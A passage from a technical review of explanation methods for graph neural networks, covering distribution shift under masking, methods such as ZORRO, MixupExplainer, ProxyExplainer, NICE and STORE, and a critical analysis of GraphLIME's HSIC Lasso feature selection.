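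The evidence is mixed on whether the problem is worse in real datasets than in synthetic ones. Zhang, Luo and Wei (2023), in *MixupExplainer*, compared the vectors that a GNN computed for whole graphs with those for explanation subgraphs. The two sets of vectors lay in different regions, and on MUTAG some of the subgraphs fell on the wrong side of the decision boundary. They argue that this can lead an explainer far from the correct explanation, mainly in real datasets, where the margin between classes is narrow, and that simple synthetic datasets with wide margins may avoid the problem. But TR3 and BA-2motifs are both synthetic, and both GNNs failed on correct explanations. A GNN may therefore fail to recognise a motif in isolation even when the motif was clearly planted.

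### Zero as a feature value

Multiplying a feature by zero does not hide it if zero already has a meaning. In Cora, for example, zero means that a word is absent. Similarly, if an atom's features encode its element as a single 1 among zeros, masking that 1 produces an atom with no element.

Masking can make an unused feature look essential. Suppose a GNN's score is $2x - 3\max(0, 1 - z)$, where $z$ is the number of bonds an atom has. Every atom in the data has at least one bond, so the second term is always zero and $z$ has no effect on the score. But setting $z$ to zero lowers the score by 3. A mask learner that multiplies features by the mask will therefore keep $z$ at a high weight to avoid this drop.

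The random replacement values in the published GNNExplainer would be at least 1 here, so masking $z$ would leave the score unchanged, but the versions in PyTorch Geometric and DGL would credit $z$. ZORRO, a hard-mask method that Yuan and colleagues describe, fills unselected features with random noise instead, but a draw of 0 or −2 for the number of bonds would cause the same error.

The argument for this cause is purely arithmetic. The experiments in this section alter edges rather than features, so they do not show how often masking features misleads an explainer in practice.

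### Shrinking messages

A mask also changes the size of what passes between nodes. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, call the resulting mismatch "Scale Drift". They measure the scale of a layer by the mean squared norm of its messages, where the squared norm of a message is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying a message by a weight $\rho_e$ multiplies its squared norm by $\rho_e^2$. Their Theorem 1 follows from this:

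$$\frac{S_{\text{masked}}}{S_{\text{original}}} = 1 - \sum_e (1 - \rho_e^2)\,\eta_e$$

Here $\eta_e$ is the fraction of the layer's original total squared norm that edge $e$ carries. The theorem states an upper bound, but the proof establishes equality. Suppose a layer has ten messages of equal size, and a mask leaves three unchanged and gives the other seven a weight of 0.3. Each message carries a tenth of the total, so the masked layer has 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.363 of the original mean squared norm. The mask has therefore reduced it by 63.7% without removing any edges.

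The proof holds the node vectors that enter each layer fixed at their original values, so it covers only the mask's direct effect on that layer, not the effect of the altered vectors on the next. In a real run, masking a message in one layer can make messages in the next layer larger. Suppose a node receives two messages, 5 and −4. Masking the −4 lowers the mean squared norm from 20.5 to 12.5, consistent with the theorem. But it also raises the sum from 1 to 5, so if the node passes on this sum, its message in the next layer is five times as large.

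According to a corollary, the drift grows at least linearly with depth, but this result is only a sum of the negative logarithms of each layer's ratio. In the example with ten messages, each layer contributes 1.01, so three layers give 3.04. Each ratio is computed from unaltered node vectors, so the product of the ratios is not the scale of any layer in an actual masked run.

Shrinkage can compound across layers. If every edge has a weight of 0.5 and nodes pass on only what they receive, a linear GNN halves its messages again at each layer. Luo, Yin and colleagues examined whether this happens in trained GNNs by measuring the scale of messages at each layer of a GCN and a graph isomorphism network (GIN), another common type. The masked messages were smaller from the first layer, and the gap persisted or widened in later layers.

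Their most useful experiment rules out bad explanations as the cause of the shift. They applied masks that matched the labelled answer exactly, with a weight of 1 for labelled edges and 0 for the rest. The GNN's representation of the graph still shifted from the original, so a better mask learner cannot eliminate the shift as long as it applies its masks by multiplication.

However, these masks are hard, and the mean squared norm counts each deleted edge as a message of size zero. The remaining first-layer messages are as large as before. In that layer, "loss of scale" therefore just means that edges are missing, and the experiment alone cannot separate its effect from that of an unfamiliar subgraph.

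To separate the two, Luo, Yin and colleagues replaced each deleted message with a random vector of the same norm, which keeps the scale but removes the information. The explainer they propose is based on the same replacement. They also repeated the comparison, keeping an equal number of random edges instead of the labelled ones. The table gives the average fall in the log probability of the original class for six tasks on molecules, so lower is better.

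| Task | Labelled share of edges | Labelled edges kept, rest zero | Labelled edges kept, rest noise | Random edges kept, rest zero | Random edges kept, rest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than four rings | 61% | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Ring of more than six atoms | 46% | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Mutagenicity | 3.8% | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Benzene ring | 13% | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
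| Alkane and carbonyl | 1.5% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 2.7% | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

Preserving the scale helped greatly on the two ring-counting tasks, where about half or more of the edges stayed intact. The reported average improvement of 78.8% comes only from the labelled edges of these two tasks. On the other four tasks, noise made little difference when the labelled edges stayed, and it did more damage than zeros when random edges stayed. In every comparison, the internal representations were at least as close to the originals with noise as with zeros, so restoring the scale affected the GNN internally but did not reliably restore the prediction.

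Loss of scale therefore cannot explain the whole shift. The results do not show how much it does explain, because random messages can themselves mislead a GNN, as Luo, Yin and colleagues acknowledge.

### From unreliable queries to misplaced credit

There is good evidence, from several datasets and types of GNN, that GNNs produce unreliable outputs on masked graphs, even when the mask is correct. The evidence that this causes explainers to credit irrelevant inputs is weaker. An experiment would have to show that an explainer gave an edge a high score, that the GNN did not use that edge on real graphs, and that the masked graphs caused the error. The available comparisons usually establish only the first point, because they rely on labelled motifs or chemical groups, which the GNN may not use.

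In the table above, random edges preserved the prediction better than the labelled ones under ordinary masking in three of the four tasks where labelled edges are scarce. On Mutagenicity, the prediction fell by 0.29 with random edges and by 0.53 with the same number of edges from the labelled groups. An objective that rewards preserving the prediction would on average score the random edges higher there. The cause could be the unfamiliar subgraphs, or the GNN may depend less on the labelled groups than chemists would expect.

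Wu and colleagues come closer by comparing the edges that explainers chose. On the digit graphs, they tested Causal Screening, which builds a hard mask by repeatedly adding the edge with the largest effect on the prediction. The GNN gave Causal Screening's subgraphs an average class probability of 0.322, compared with 0.170 for GNNExplainer's. But only 19.5% of the edges that Causal Screening chose belonged to the digit, compared with 57.8% for GNNExplainer. The greedy search found higher-scoring subgraphs with fewer labelled edges, as it would in the two-edge model. Across explainers and datasets, the share of labelled edges in an explanation correlated negatively with its class probability in most cases.

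Altered graphs may not be the main source of error, because avoiding them isn't enough to make an explainer accurate. One method that avoids them scores edges by their squared gradients on the original graph. On TR3, 86.5% of the edges it chose were in the motif, compared with 56.3% for GNNExplainer. On the digit graphs, GNNExplainer did better, with 57.8% compared with 33.0% for the gradients.

PGExplainer's results on BA-2motifs show misplaced credit more directly, but they don't show its cause. Chen and colleagues scored it by AUC, which here is the chance that a random motif edge ranks above a random base edge. The AUC averaged 0.672 over ten seeds, with a spread of 0.326. Since AUC cannot exceed 1, a spread that wide means at least one run scored below 0.5, so base edges usually outranked motif edges in that run. The base edges carry no information about whether the motif is a house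 or a cycle, so they are irrelevant to the task. It is not known whether the GNN in that run ignored them, and PGExplainer's own training also varies with the seed.

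## Reducing the distribution shift

A GNN's outputs on altered graphs would be more trustworthy if those graphs looked more like its training data. Researchers have tried to reduce this shift by changing the mask, the graph that the GNN receives, the messages inside the GNN, or the GNN itself. Each method removes only some causes of the shift. Some methods also make it harder to tell a good explanation from a bad one, because they preserve the prediction whichever edges the explainer keeps.

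### Realistic replacement values

A hard mask avoids fractional values, but it still has to replace what it removes with something. *ZORRO* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) uses random values from the dataset, as the published GNNExplainer does. It selects a set of nodes and a set of features, keeps the values of the selected features at the selected nodes, and replaces all the others with random draws. To score a selection, it repeats the draws 100 times and records how often the GNN still predicts the original class. It starts with the node or feature that gives the highest rate, then keeps adding whichever candidate raises the rate most, until the rate passes a threshold such as 85%.

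A small example from the same paper shows why zeros are a poor replacement. A GNN predicts class 1 if the features of four nodes add up to at least 0. If removed features become zero, an explanation that selects nothing gives a sum of 0 and preserves the prediction. Replacing the features with random values can reveal the error, because a single −1 with zeros elsewhere makes the sum negative and changes the class. The same problem occurs on the PubMed citation network, where setting every feature to zero left the prediction unchanged for 36% of nodes with a GCN and 50% with a GIN.

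ZORRO removes two causes of the shift, fractional values and values that a feature never takes in the data. It also keeps all the edges. But it draws each feature's value separately, so it can still produce combinations that never occur, such as an atom coded as two elements at once.

ZORRO scores well on its own measure, as expected, because it optimises that measure. A comparison of mask sizes is more informative. Funke and colleagues scale each mask's values to add up to 1 and compute the entropy, which is highest when all the values are equal. Cora has 1,433 word features, so the maximum is log 1,433, or 7.27. GNNExplainer's feature masks averaged 7.27 for all four types of GNN in the test, so they gave nearly equal weight to every word. ZORRO's masks averaged 1.91 for the GCN, about the entropy of a mask that spreads its weight equally over seven words.

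GraphMask, which Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov published in 2021, replaces messages rather than features. It trains a small network to decide, for each edge in each layer, whether the GNN needs the message $m$. If not, a baseline vector $b$ takes its place:

$$\tilde m = z\,m + (1-z)\,b$$

The gate $z$ is usually exactly 0 or 1. When GraphMask drops a message, the node still receives a baseline along that edge, so the node is not isolated and its input does not shrink to zero. GraphMask learns the baselines during training, with an objective that favors preserving predictions while keeping few messages. The objective does not require a baseline to resemble a real message, and a baseline could even supply evidence for a common class.

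Hard masks that delete edges do not solve the problem of subgraphs that never occur alone. In the two-edge model, the highest-scoring graph has only whole edges, but it never appears in the data. In *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how far correct, labelled explanations lie from complete graphs. For node degrees, clustering and graph spectra, they computed a distance that is zero when two sets of graphs have the same distribution of that statistic. On MUTAG, the three distances added up to 1.032 for the labelled explanations and 0.813 for PGExplainer's. The labelled explanations were farther from the complete graphs, so a more accurate explainer may query the GNN on graphs that are less like them.

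Zhao and colleagues keep the bare subgraph but add a penalty if the GNN's internal vectors for it differ from those for the original graph. This can rule out a subgraph that leads the GNN to the right class for a different reason. However, the penalty also counts against the correct subgraph if it is unlike the graphs the GNN was trained on, and adding irrelevant background edges may reduce the penalty.

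### Supplying a background

To explain a graph $a$, MixupExplainer, by Zhang, Luo and Wei, attaches the explanation to another graph's background before running the GNN.

1. Pick another graph $b$ at random, ignoring its label.
2. Run the explainer on both graphs to get edge masks $M_a$ and $M_b$.
3. Combine the explanation of $a$ with what remains of $b$ after removing its own explanation.
4. Join the two parts with a few random edges.
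5. Run the GNN on the result and adjust the explainer so that the prediction matches the class of $a$.

If $A_b$ is the adjacency matrix of $b$, the edge weights in step 3 are

$$M_{\text{mix}} = \lambda M_a + (A_b - \lambda M_b)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and perfect masks, a house from one BA-2motifs graph is attached to the random base of another, much as in the training data. Zhang, Luo and Wei prove that mixed graphs are at least as close to the original distribution as bare explanations are. They assume that explanations and backgrounds occur independently, in which case the mixed graphs have exactly the original distribution.

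Chen, Zhang and colleagues object that real graphs often violate this assumption. If a chemical group occurs only on carbon rings, for example, attaching it to a chain creates a molecule unlike any in the data. The proof also leaves out the random joining edges and assumes the masks are already correct. Early in training, when mask values are near 0.5, half of $b$'s own motif is mixed in with its background and may indicate the wrong class. The mixed graph still has fractional weights. As the formulas are written, it also contains all the nodes of both graphs, so two 25-node graphs become one with 50 nodes.

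A more serious doubt comes from a test with PGExplainer on BA-2motifs, where MixupExplainer did best with $\lambda = 0.1$. At this value, no edge from $a$ has a weight above 0.1, while every edge of $b$, including those in its motif, has a weight of at least 0.9. The GNN therefore receives an almost unaltered copy of $b$, which may belong to the other class. This graph is close to the training data, but it hardly tests whether $a$'s motif is sufficient on a new background. It is unclear why this setting gives better explanations.

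The reported improvements are large on BA-2motifs, where mixing raised GNNExplainer's AUC from 0.660 to 0.869 and PGExplainer's from 0.679 to 0.920. On MUTAG, GNNExplainer rose from 0.539 to 0.612 and PGExplainer from 0.843 to 0.871. The GNN's vectors for the original graphs were also more similar to those for the mixed graphs than to those for the labelled explanations alone, with average cosine similarities of 0.901 and 0.579 on BA-2motifs.

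ProxyExplainer, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, generates a new background from the graph's own. An explainer like PGExplainer first splits the graph into an explanation and a background. One autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, reconstructs the explanation. A second autoencoder rebuilds the background with random variation. The sum of the two outputs is the proxy graph, which goes to the GNN. Training alternates between the autoencoders, which learn to make the proxy resemble the original graph, and the explainer, which learns to find a small explanation that preserves the prediction.

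This avoids the independence assumption and brings the graphs closer to the data. On MUTAG, the summed distance fell from 1.032 for the labelled explanations to 0.317 for the proxies. The proxies still have fractional edges because the autoencoders output edge probabilities.

A larger problem is that the remainder also reaches the GNN. If the explainer misses the motif, the motif stays in the remainder, and the second autoencoder tries to rebuild it. If it succeeds, the GNN predicts the right class and the explainer incurs no penalty for its mistake. The explainer learns to select the motif only to the extent that random variation damages it in the remainder. MixupExplainer avoids this problem because it discards the remainder of $a$.

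ProxyExplainer had the highest AUC on all six datasets in its original paper. Two later comparisons gave much lower figures.

| Dataset | Chen, Zhang and colleagues, GCN | Chen, Ni and colleagues, GCN | Luo, Yin and colleagues, GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.977 | 0.614 | 0.664 |
| Benzene | 0.845 | 0.584 | 0.654 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.934 | 0.678 | 0.605 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.758 | 0.718 | 0.656 |
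| BA-2motifs | 0.935 | 0.729 | – |

The gap between the first two columns may come from the number of GNNs tested. Chen, Ni and colleagues trained a new GNN for each run. The original paper reports ten runs, but a gradient method in the same table had a standard deviation of 0.000 on every dataset, which suggests that all ten runs explained the same GNN. A faulty reimplementation is an unlikely cause, because the two papers have the same lead author. PGExplainer's AUC on MUTAG also fell between these two papers, from 0.832 to 0.533. A high score on one trained GNN is therefore weak evidence that an explainer will do well on another.

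In the comparison with retrained GCNs, MixupExplainer beat ProxyExplainer on BA-2motifs (0.847 against 0.729) and MUTAG (0.799 against 0.614) but did worse on the other three datasets. On Alkane-Carbonyl it scored 0.444, below chance. This fits the objection that backgrounds are not interchangeable in real molecules, though MUTAG is an exception.

### Replacing messages with noise

Luo, Yin and colleagues developed their explainer, NICE, to counter Scale Drift, the shrinking of messages under a mask. It replaces each message $m$ with a mixture of the message and random noise:

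$$\tilde m = \sqrt{\rho}\,m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon$$

They call this Noise Corruption. The noise $\varepsilon$ has a random direction and the same length as $m$. At $\rho = 1$ the message is intact, and at $\rho = 0$ it is pure noise. The noise is as likely to point along the message as against it, so the cross term in the squared length averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde m\|^2 = \rho\,\|m\|^2 + (1-\rho)\,\|m\|^2 = \|m\|^2$$

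Multiplying the message (3, 4) by a mask of 0.25 reduces its length from 5 to 1.25. Noise Corruption with $\rho = 0.25$ keeps the mean squared length at its original value of 25.

This result covers single messages, but a GNN usually adds messages together. Four identical messages of length 1 have a sum of length 4. Four independent noise vectors that replace them partly cancel, so their sum typically has a length of about 2. Noise Corruption can therefore still shrink what a node receives.

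Noise Corruption reduces one kind of distribution shift but also adds another, because its random directions are unlikely to resemble the messages the GNN was trained on. In the first layer of a GIN, a message is a node's feature vector, and a random vector does not correspond to any atom. In later layers, messages often have no negative entries because the previous layer sets negative values to zero. A random direction with 32 entries, the size of the hidden vectors in these experiments, has no negative entries about once in four billion draws.

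In the earlier comparison of masking with noise, noise preserved the prediction best on the task of detecting more than four rings, but random edges preserved it almost as well as the labelled ones. Since almost any explanation preserves the prediction in this case, the query does not help an explainer choose among explanations.

A more useful measure is how much better the labelled edges preserve the prediction than random edges do. The table shows this difference, calculated from the averages that Luo, Yin and colleagues report. A positive number means the labelled edges did better.

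| Task | Masking | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| More than four rings | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Ring of more than six atoms | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Mutagenicity | −0.24 | −0.08 |
| Benzene ring | −0.39 | −0.31 |
| Alkane and carbonyl | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | −0.05 | 0.02 |

By this measure, noise helped on the last four tasks, where it had seemed to help little or not at all. On these tasks it did more damage when the wrong edges stayed, which is what an explainer needs. The improvements are small compared with the variation between molecules, and random edges still did better than labelled ones on two of the tasks.

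Like PGExplainer, NICE first trains a network to choose $\rho$ for every edge. The loss combines the average fall in the log probability over 16 noise draws, the variation between draws, and a penalty on the sum of the $\rho$ values. NICE then moves from pure noise to the learned values in 16 steps and credits each edge with its contribution to restoring the prediction along the way.

In a benchmark of eight molecular tasks, NICE had the highest AUC on every task and averaged 0.840. The strongest competitor, ConfExplainer, which corrects for unreliable GNN outputs, averaged 0.764, followed by ProxyExplainer at 0.654 and GNNExplainer at 0.637. A plain gradient method was close on Mutagenicity, at 0.849 against 0.871 for NICE. The benchmark did not compare NICE with local surrogates.

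These scores do not establish that the noise is responsible, because NICE also differs from its competitors in its loss and in how it scores edges. The reported ablations remove parts of the loss, but none replaces the noise with ordinary masking while keeping everything else the same. *NICE* is also a preprint, and its benchmark measures agreement with chemical labels rather than with what the GNN uses.

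### Retraining the model

Chen, Ni and colleagues leave the masks alone and train a stand-in GNN that can handle them. Their method, STORE, runs in a loop.

1. Train an explainer on the original GNN and select the top 90% of edges in each training graph.
2. Make a weighted copy of each graph, with high random weights on the selected edges and low ones on the rest.
3. Train a stand-in GNN on the original graphs and the weighted copies.
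4. Train a new explainer on the stand-in, and repeat from step 2 with the top 70% of edges and then the top 50%.

The final explainer's masks serve as explanations of the original GNN. The edge weights come from two bell-shaped distributions with little overlap, one for selected edges and one for the others. A difference of 0.5 between the means worked best on two of three datasets. With that difference, selected edges have weights around 0.75 and the others around 0.25.

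Retraining produces a stand-in model whose training data includes fractional edges. It also helps with incomplete subgraphs, since the stand-in was more accurate than the original model when the background edges had almost no weight. STORE does not address feature masks.

With GCNs, STORE raised the average AUC in 23 of 25 combinations of explainer and dataset. PGExplainer gained the most, rising from 0.533 to 0.774 on MUTAG and from 0.672 to 0.758 on BA-2motifs. GNNExplainer rose only from 0.707 to 0.720 and from 0.515 to 0.528. Scores varied widely between runs, and even after retraining, PGExplainer had a standard deviation of 0.232 on BA-2motifs.

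One ablation casts doubt on the explanation for these gains. Chen, Ni and colleagues also trained stand-ins on edge weights drawn at random between 0 and 1, regardless of what the explainer had selected. If unfamiliar weights were the main problem, this should have helped. Instead, on all three datasets tested, PGExplainer's AUC was slightly lower than with no retraining (0.631 against 0.672 on BA-2motifs, for example). Random weights may be poor training data, because they can nearly erase a motif while the label stays the same. But the result could also mean that STORE works by teaching the stand-in to rely on the edges the explainer selected, in which case the loop could reinforce an early mistake.

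The stand-in also learns from the true labels, whereas a surrogate would normally learn from the outputs of the model it represents. The original GCN misclassified about 21% of the MUTAG training molecules, and on those molecules training pushes the stand-in away from the model it is supposed to explain. If the original GNN uses a shortcut, the stand-in may not learn the same one.

Proposition 4.1 in the same paper gives conditions under which the two models share an explanation in two-class tasks. It assumes that each label has a unique explanation, a small subgraph that carries nearly all the information about that label, and that this explanation stays the same when the graph gains nodes or edges. Both models must also have error rates close to the lowest possible.

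A shortcut can violate these conditions in more than one way, and the proposition does not cover such cases. Suppose every house in a dataset is attached to a tree and every cycle to a random graph. The motif and the base each determine the label, so the explanation is not unique. The original GNN could use the base while the stand-in uses the motif, and neither would make errors. If the base instead matches the label in only 90% of cases, the explanation may be unique, but a GNN that relies on the base is wrong 10% of the time, so it is not close to optimal.

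The experiments do not meet the conditions either. In Fluoride-Carbonyl, a molecule is positive if it contains both fluoride and a carbonyl group, so a perfect classifier is possible. The original GCN reached a test accuracy of only 75.0% and the stand-in 75.2%, while the GIN in *NICE* reached 96.3%.

The condition on larger graphs is also hard to satisfy when one class is defined by the absence of something. In the Benzene dataset, for example, adding a benzene ring to a molecule without one reverses its label. The new molecule contains the original, so the condition requires both to have the same explanation despite their opposite labels. The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the explanation of the labels is unique, then applies this to explanations of the models' predictions without showing that they also explain the labels.

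Comparing the two models directly gives better evidence. They predicted the same class for 93.5% of test graphs on BA-2motifs, 82.8% on Fluoride-Carbonyl and 80.3% on MUTAG. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 87.0%, 62.6% and 65.5%. The stand-in clearly resembles the original, but the two disagree on about one in five MUTAG molecules.

Their explanations also overlapped by 76.8% on MUTAG. This figure is hard to interpret because Chen, Ni and colleagues do not state how many edges each explanation contained, and two random halves of a graph's edges would already overlap by 50%. A higher overlap would also not necessarily be better, since STORE is meant to correct the original explanations.

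Training the stand-in on the original GNN's outputs instead of the true labels could make STORE more faithful. It would also be sensible to discard any explanation where the two models predict different classes. The models may agree on every unaltered graph for different reasons, so it is also worth removing the highlighted edges from the original graph and running the original GNN again.

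## Fitting GraphLIME to a node's neighbourhood

GraphLIME never alters the graph, so it avoids distribution shift. But it can learn only from existing differences among the nodes around the one being explained, and this causes most of its errors.

GraphLIME is named after LIME, an older method for explaining any kind of model. LIME makes altered copies of an input, runs the model on them and fits a linear model to the results. Huang and colleagues replaced the altered copies with the target node's real neighbours, and the linear model with HSIC Lasso, which can also detect nonlinear relations.

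### From neighbours to a list of features

The algorithm has six steps.

1. Collect the target node and every node within N hops of it.
2. Run the GNN on the unaltered graph. For each collected node, record its own features and the probability that the GNN gives to the class in question.
3. For each feature, build a matrix that shows how similar each pair of collected nodes is on that feature. Build another matrix that shows how similar their predictions are.
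4. Centre and normalise all the matrices.
5. Use HSIC Lasso to find the weighted sum of feature matrices that best reproduces the prediction matrix.
6. Report the K features with the largest weights.

One run of the GNN supplies all the predictions, and the method needs neither gradients nor access to the model's internals.

Huang and colleagues describe the output recorded in step 2 as the probability of a certain class, but their formula for comparing outputs also accepts the full list of class probabilities. Using a single class is better for a user who wants to know why the GNN chose that class, because with the full list, a word can be credited for separating two other classes from each other.

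The similarity in step 3 is a Gaussian kernel. For two values $a$ and $b$ it equals

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(a-b)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is 1 when the values are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width $\sigma$ controls how quickly it falls. Centring in step 4 shifts the entries so that every row and column adds up to zero. Normalising then divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

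### Relevance and redundancy

Yamada, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2012), in *High-Dimensional Feature Selection by Feature-Wise Kernelized Lasso*, introduced HSIC Lasso as a way to choose features from any table of data. In GraphLIME's version, $\bar L$ is the prediction matrix after step 4, $\bar S_k$ is the matrix for feature $k$, and the coefficients $\beta_k$ solve

$$\min_{\beta_1, \dots, \beta_d \ge 0}\ \frac12 \Big\| \bar L - \sum_k \beta_k \bar S_k \Big\|_F^2 + \rho \sum_k \beta_k$$

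The first term measures how badly the weighted feature matrices reproduce the prediction matrix. The second is a lasso penalty, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Yamada, Jitkrittum and colleagues rule out negative coefficients because they would make the selected features hard to interpret.

Multiplying out the square gives a form that is easier to read:

$$\frac12 - \sum_k \beta_k\, \text{NHSIC}(k, y) + \frac12 \sum_{k,m} \beta_k \beta_m\, \text{NHSIC}(k, m) + \rho \sum_k \beta_k$$

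NHSIC is the normalised Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of statistical dependence. $\text{NHSIC}(k, y)$ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of $\bar S_k$ and $\bar L$. It is 1 when the two matrices are identical. With unlimited data and a suitable kernel such as the Gaussian, it is 0 only if the feature and the output are independent.

The sum with a minus sign lowers the objective when a feature that depends strongly on the output is given weight. The double sum penalises redundant features. If two features depend strongly on each other, giving weight to both raises the objective, so one of them tends to drop out.

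GraphLIME works with similarities, so it can find relations that a correlation would miss. Suppose a feature has the values −1, 0, 0 and 1 at four nodes, and the GNN's outputs are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The correlation is zero because the output is high at both extremes, but NHSIC is 0.38 with a feature width of 1.

### An example with four nodes

Suppose GraphLIME collects four nodes with outputs 1, 1, 0 and 0. Feature A has the values 1, 1, 0 and 0, and feature B has the values 1, 0, 1 and 0. The method compares nodes in pairs.

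| Pair of nodes | Output | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Same | Same | Different |
| 1 and 3 | Different | Different | Same |
| 1 and 4 | Different | Different | Different |
| 2 and 3 | Different | Different | Different |
| 2 and 4 | Different | Different | Same |
| 3 and 4 | Same | Same | Different |

After centring and normalising, each matrix has an entry of 1/4 where two nodes have the same value and −1/4 where they differ. Each matrix has 16 entries, one for each ordered pair of nodes, including each node paired with itself. For feature A, all 16 entries match those of the output matrix, so NHSIC is 16 × 1/16 = 1. For feature B, eight entries match and eight have the opposite sign, so NHSIC is 0. NHSIC between A and B is also 0.

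With a penalty of 0.1, the objective becomes

$$\frac12 - \beta_A + \frac12\beta_A^2 + \frac12\beta_B^2 + 0.1(\beta_A + \beta_B)$$

The minimum is at $\beta_A = 0.9$ and $\beta_B = 0$. GraphLIME has picked the right feature if the GNN responds to A.

If K is 2, the top two features include B, even though its coefficient is zero. A safer rule selects only the features with positive coefficients, as *Post-selection inference with HSIC-Lasso* (2020) does, and treats K as an upper limit.

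A feature with the values 0, 0, 1 and 1 would also have an NHSIC of 1, because it separates the same pairs of nodes. When both the feature and the output take only two values, NHSIC equals the square of their correlation, which removes the sign. GraphLIME can therefore identify a word as important without showing whether it counts for or against the class, and the word may not occur in the target paper.

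### Association without use

Now suppose the nodes also have a feature C, which is identical to A at these four nodes but differs from it elsewhere in the graph. There the GNN's output depends only on A, so C is irrelevant to the model. But within this neighbourhood, the objective depends on the coefficients of A and C only through their sum.

| $\beta_A$ | $\beta_B$ | $\beta_C$ | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
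| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.095 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.095 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.095 |

C can receive any share of the 0.9, including all of it. The redundancy term discourages crediting both features in full but does not identify which one the GNN uses. The split depends on details of the solver, such as how it breaks ties.

Toyokuni and Yamada (2023), in *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC*, point out that HSIC Lasso is a convex problem, so a solver can find a global optimum. They expect this to make its results more stable than those of non-convex methods, among which they include GNNExplainer. But many different explanations may share the lowest value of the objective, as the last three rows of the table do.

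Exact ties between words are unavoidable in small neighbourhoods. Four Cora papers can be split into two groups in only seven ways, and each word that appears in some but not all of them marks one of these splits. Cora's 1,433 words therefore fall into at most seven distinguishable groups, plus the words that all four papers contain or lack. A list of ten words must then include ties or words with no credit.

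More nodes help if A and C differ at some of them. In the simple case where the output still equals A, one such node is enough to give A all the credit. But real predictions depend on more than one feature, so C may happen to match them better than A does.

GraphLIME measures how strongly features are associated with the GNN's predictions within a neighbourhood, so it can report a word that the GNN does not use. Changing one reported word and running the GNN again can show whether the GNN uses it, though this introduces a small distribution shift.

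### When the neighbours' predictions hardly vary

If the GNN gives exactly the same output for all the collected nodes, every entry of the prediction matrix is 1. Centring turns the matrix into zeros, and normalising it would mean dividing by zero. GraphLIME cannot produce an explanation in this case, so its code has to check for it.

Outputs that are almost equal cause a less obvious problem. If the four outputs are 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.98 instead of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the normalised matrix is the same, and feature A still gets a coefficient of 0.9. But A now explains a difference of one percentage point between predictions that all favour the same class, not why the GNN chose that class. This is probably common in citation networks, because linked papers often share a subject. Checking the range of the recorded probabilities before interpreting the coefficients would reveal the problem.

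The same limitation applies to features. Suppose every paper in the neighbourhood contains the word "neural", and the GNN relies on it to put them all in the same class. The matrix for that word is also zero after centring, so the word cannot receive credit. GraphLIME explains why predictions differ between neighbours but misses any reason the neighbours share.

### Chance matches

A feature with no connection to the GNN can match the predictions by accident. Suppose each feature is a fair coin flip at each node. With four nodes, a feature matches the output pattern or its exact opposite with a probability of 2/16, or 1/8. If there are ten such features, the chance that at least one matches is

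$$1 - \left(\frac78\right)^{10} \approx 0.74$$

With ten nodes, the probability that a single feature matches falls to 1/512, and the probability that at least one of ten features matches is 2%. In a dataset with as many features as Cora, about three would still match by chance on average.

These figures are only illustrative, because real word features are sparse. Suppose instead that each word occurs in 1% of papers, independently of everything else. If the GNN's outputs divide ten papers into two groups of five, an accidental match is almost impossible, because the word would have to occur in all five papers of one group and none of the other. But if nine papers have the same output and one differs, any word that occurs only in the odd paper matches perfectly, and about 13 of 1,433 words would do so by chance. Collecting more nodes hardly helps, as 50 papers with one exception would still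 leave about nine such words. These words all have the same pattern, so the credit can be split among them in any proportion, as with A and C.

Normalisation contributes to this problem. The original HSIC Lasso did not normalise the matrices, which gave common words larger scores than rare ones. Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2016), in *Ultra High-Dimensional Nonlinear Feature Selection for Big Biological Data*, added normalisation because a larger unnormalised score may not mean a stronger association. That is a good reason, but normalisation also lets a word that occurs once score as highly as a word that occurs in half the papers.

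A node's neighbourhood can provide far fewer samples than the datasets on which HSIC Lasso has worked well. The six classification datasets in the 2012 experiments had 100 to 210 samples each. In Cora, a paper has four links on average, according to *Private Graph Extraction via Feature Explanations* (2022), so one hop yields about five nodes, including the paper itself. CoraML, a related citation dataset, averages 2.75 links.

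The statistical theory also assumes conditions that a neighbourhood does not meet. Yamada, Jitkrittum and colleagues assume independent samples, whereas a GNN computes the predictions for nearby nodes from overlapping sets of features. They note that the error in estimated HSIC shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ samples, which is slow when $n$ is five. The standard estimate also cannot be negative, so it can only overestimate the dependence when the true value is zero. *Post-selection inference with HSIC-Lasso* replaces it with asymptotically normal estimators and derives significance tests that account for the selection step. Those results hold for large samples, so they are of little help in a small neighbourhood.

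Yamada, Jitkrittum and colleagues mention stability selection, which is more practical here, although they suggest it for handling large samples. It runs HSIC Lasso many times on random subsets of the data and counts how often each feature is selected. In GraphLIME, a word whose score depends on a single paper would not be selected when the subset left that paper out. Shuffling the order of the features between runs may also expose ties that the solver would otherwise break the same way each time.

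### What a node's own features leave out

GraphLIME's regression pairs each node's prediction with that node's own features. It omits the features of the node's neighbours, which the GNN also uses. The regression can therefore miss an input even when it is the only one that the GNN relies on.

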